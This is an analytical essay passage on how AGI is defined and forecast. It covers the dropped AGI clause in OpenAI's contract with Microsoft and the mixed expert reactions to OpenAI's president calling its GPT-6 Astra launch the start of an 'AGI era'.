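A capable system may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. A commenter on the remote-worker market pointed out that a Turing test requires an AI to deceive people, so an honest one that admitted to being a machine would fail however capable it was. Another noted that the absence of a pass proves nothing if nobody runs the test. Forecasters on such questions are partly predicting whether someone will organise a long and expensive contest. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus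 predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an earlier median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI. The question was still open after that month, so no system had officially met all four criteria, but this does not show which ability, if any, was missing.

The opposite risk with a demanding standard is that important changes may come long before any system meets it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI may automate AI research before most other work, because this research is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers companies a large competitive advantage. Some extrapolations, which the paper calls tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that last months. Such a system would not count as AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel if it fell short in even one mainly non-physical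 occupation, such as accountancy.

Part of this change had already happened by November 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) rates the automation of AI research from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). Anthropic estimated that more than 90 per cent of its work had reached at least AL3, where "AI collaborates". OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. These are the companies' own figures, and an agent's workday may achieve much less than a researcher's. Even so, someone who waited for a system to meet the panel's standard would have missed a large change in how companies build AI.

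Some experts on the panel seem to expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the definition of AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, the level the survey calls a "technology of the millennium". But their median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is based on medians.

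The institute mostly asks its panel narrower questions, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A transport department could use the forecast date directly, and anyone could check it by counting trips.

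## AGI as a contract trigger and as a company's claim

For nearly seven years, part of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on when AGI arrived. The two companies dropped the condition in April 2026, and no payment or licence depended on AGI's arrival by the time OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" in September.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through later announcements and describes its effect as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 phrase could also mean, more narrowly, that Microsoft would keep the older models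 but have no claim on AGI itself. Under either reading, OpenAI's board could have denied Microsoft the most valuable product of its investment by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

The only public definition was the vague one in OpenAI's charter, but OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more definite one in 2023. In December 2024, TechCrunch summarised a report by The Information that cited documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under the definition in those documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

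A profit test replaces the tasks, the people and the conditions with a sum of money. A system that made $100 billion in profit by placing advertisements would pass even if it could do nothing else, while one that could do almost any job might fail if competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The reported test also required only that the systems be able to generate the profit, so OpenAI might have claimed to pass before earning the money, and the dispute would then have been about a business forecast.

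In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. Their joint statement, published by Microsoft (2025), said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but it named no panel members and gave no criteria. The statement also reduced how much depended on the verdict, and the amendment of 27 April 2026, published by Microsoft (2026), reduced it further.

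| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None; OpenAI may sell through any cloud company |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
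| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Agreement lasts until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a panel because they would have wanted opposite verdicts. A press report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 per cent. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and all of it was subject to that share, a verdict twelve months earlier would have saved it $10 billion. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. If that definition was still the reported profit test, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI research.

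The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) took to mean that the clause was gone. OpenAI's president later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

This history partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried to make AGI a usable condition, then replaced it with a date and a cap. Microsoft presented greater predictability as a benefit of the change. But the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal. The clause may have been one item in a larger bargain. It was also never really tested, because OpenAI does not appear to have declared AGI under it.

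### Brockman's claim and the reactions

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the amendment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials did not claim Astra was AGI.

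His main reason was that Astra can operate a computer much as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he explained that AI systems had needed a specially written connector for each program, and that many programs offered no way to connect. A model that reads the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse can in principle work with any of them. This is a reasonable argument for generality, since using a computer this way greatly widens the range of digital tasks a system can attempt. It doesn't show how well the system does those tasks, such as whether it gets the accounts right after opening an accounting program.

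Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than at a single moment, contrary to his original prediction (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He thought people might look back in a few years and choose Astra as the start. In the Stratechery interview, he said that a system should be able to learn from a user and adapt, and that it made no difference whether the system stored its memories in the model or in a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, because they regard such notes as a workaround for a missing ability.

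Sam Altman had already played down the term. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). On a podcast shortly before Brockman's remarks, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term" and said declaring AGI would have no significance. He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, according to Information Age.

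Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after OpenAI released Astra. He had said much the same in March, before the release. Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, though agreeing with Brockman might have gained it attention. Astra had almost reached full marks on the foundation's test with OpenAI's preferred harness, and the foundation described the model as a "noticeable step-function change" in ability. But it pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it had warned from the start that a full score would not be proof of AGI.

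Forrester judged Astra to be "competent AGI", the most favourable verdict from outside the industry, using criteria it had published in August 2025. The criteria describe software that works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", carries out related tasks over days and notices gaps in its knowledge. Publishing them in advance made it harder to adjust them to suit Astra. But a system that is effective in only one domain would be narrow AI on DeepMind's scale. Forrester also relies mainly on Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't test multi-day office work.

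The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI. Its review separated tests of Astra itself from estimates and from earlier systems' results, and treated a missing test as a gap in the evidence instead of a failure by the model.

Academic researchers were sceptical for different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't, but he didn't give an example. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, thought no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University criticised OpenAI for changing published figures after the launch. OpenAI had cut Astra's reported hallucination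 rate from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back. Reuel and Hardy attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test with slightly different settings to get the highest score.

### Astra against the definitions

Many of these people were judging Astra by different standards. The table sets the published evidence against the main definitions.

| Definition | Published evidence on Astra | Result |
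|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on multi-stage work processes and 59.3% on realistic office tasks, by OpenAI's figures | Not shown |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | The definition names no tasks or people | Can't be checked |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No agreed tasks or required share of them | Can't be checked yet |
| 100 points in *A Definition of AGI* | No published score, but signs of weak long-term memory | Can be checked; probably not met |
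| Legg's minimal AGI | No published search for ordinary tasks that Astra fails | Can be disproved, but nobody has published a proper attempt |
| ARC Prize's ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as people | Fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels, with one harness | Met for one kind of puzzle |
| Expert tier (Chen and colleagues) | 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and strong results in science and coding | Probably met |
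| Forrester's competent AGI | Builds its own tools and learns within a session | Met, in Forrester's judgement |

The evidence doesn't show that Astra meets either of the two requirements in the charter's definition. The two scores don't suggest that it can do most work reliably, but without professionals' scores on the same tasks, they also don't prove that it is worse than people. OpenAI's own comparison with professionals, GDPval, would have been more useful, but the newsletter Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI left it out of both the launch announcement and the system card. On autonomy, Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* notes that OpenAI's launch page describes Astra as waiting for the user's input when a task reaches a consequential decision. This may be a sensible design choice rather than a lack of ability, but a system built to ask permission is not "highly autonomous" in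 the ordinary sense.

*A Definition of AGI* is the most likely to give a clear answer, because it lists its tests and requires full marks. A system that can't retain new information for days can't score 100, however well it does elsewhere. Forrester considers Astra to be AGI but says that Astra's learning "dies with the run". If Hendrycks's memory tests confirmed this, Astra would fail, and nobody would need to grade the other nine abilities.

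Astra most clearly meets definitions that others thought earlier models had already met. Chen and colleagues concluded this months before the launch, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did so in 2023. Anyone who accepts their reasoning has little reason to date the AGI era from September 2026. In his argument about computer use, Brockman does identify a new ability in Astra, but that ability is not sufficient for AGI under any of the main definitions.

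Astra's gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were also uneven in independent tests. At launch, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did much better than Sol at operating computers and working as a coding agent, but Live Science reports that it did worse at analysing long documents. How much improvement a company noticed might therefore depend on what it used the model for.

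### What people did about it

No contract changed because of Brockman's claim, and no regulator or company appears to have changed its rules. The closest thing to a practical response came from Forrester, which advised its clients to change their planning, but it told them to ask what they would do if the next stage, "independent AGI", arrived the following year. A client could use Forrester's finding that Astra needs close supervision to decide how many staff to keep, but that finding would be just as useful without the AGI label.

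OpenAI did act on Astra's cyber rating. Astra was the first model the company rated Critical under its safety rules, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber tasks. Some restrictions had other causes. Forlini reports that the limited initial release also gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity, and the delay followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

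Governments had no rule that a claim of AGI could trigger. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) sets out what they could do. In the United States, an executive order from June let developers voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access to models before a broad release, but it authorised no licensing or approval. The director of the National Security Agency decided which models the order covered, using classified benchmarks. Since 2 August, the European Commission had been able to evaluate a model if the documentation was inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raised an alert. American officials examined Astra before its release, and Brockman said they asked for no changes.

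Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as support for their view that AGI gives nobody a reason to act, since OpenAI used only the cyber rating to decide which features to restrict. Altman had come close to the same view when he said that a declaration would have no significance.

The other explanation is that this claim wasn't credible enough to act on. Brockman offered a personal opinion that his company didn't formally endorse, and the foundation whose test he cited declined to support it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggested that it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. People often ignore a weak claim about something important. If a company's president said that its new drug probably cured cancer but left patients to decide, hospitals would wait for the trial without concluding that a cure was unimportant.

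Credibility can't explain the whole difference, though, because the cyber rating was also OpenAI's own judgement. It led to action because OpenAI had written down beforehand what the rating meant and what would follow. The Microsoft clause had also attached consequences to AGI, which shows that people can agree on what reaching AGI would trigger, but its public versions never included a usable definition. The lack of response in September is therefore fairly good evidence that announcing AGI without a definition achieves little, but weak evidence that AGI could never be a milestone.

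If a claim of AGI were verified and changed nothing, that would be much stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The October 2025 terms came closest to allowing such a test. If they had still applied in September, OpenAI would have had to either submit Brockman's opinion to the expert panel or keep sharing revenue with Microsoft as if AGI had not arrived.
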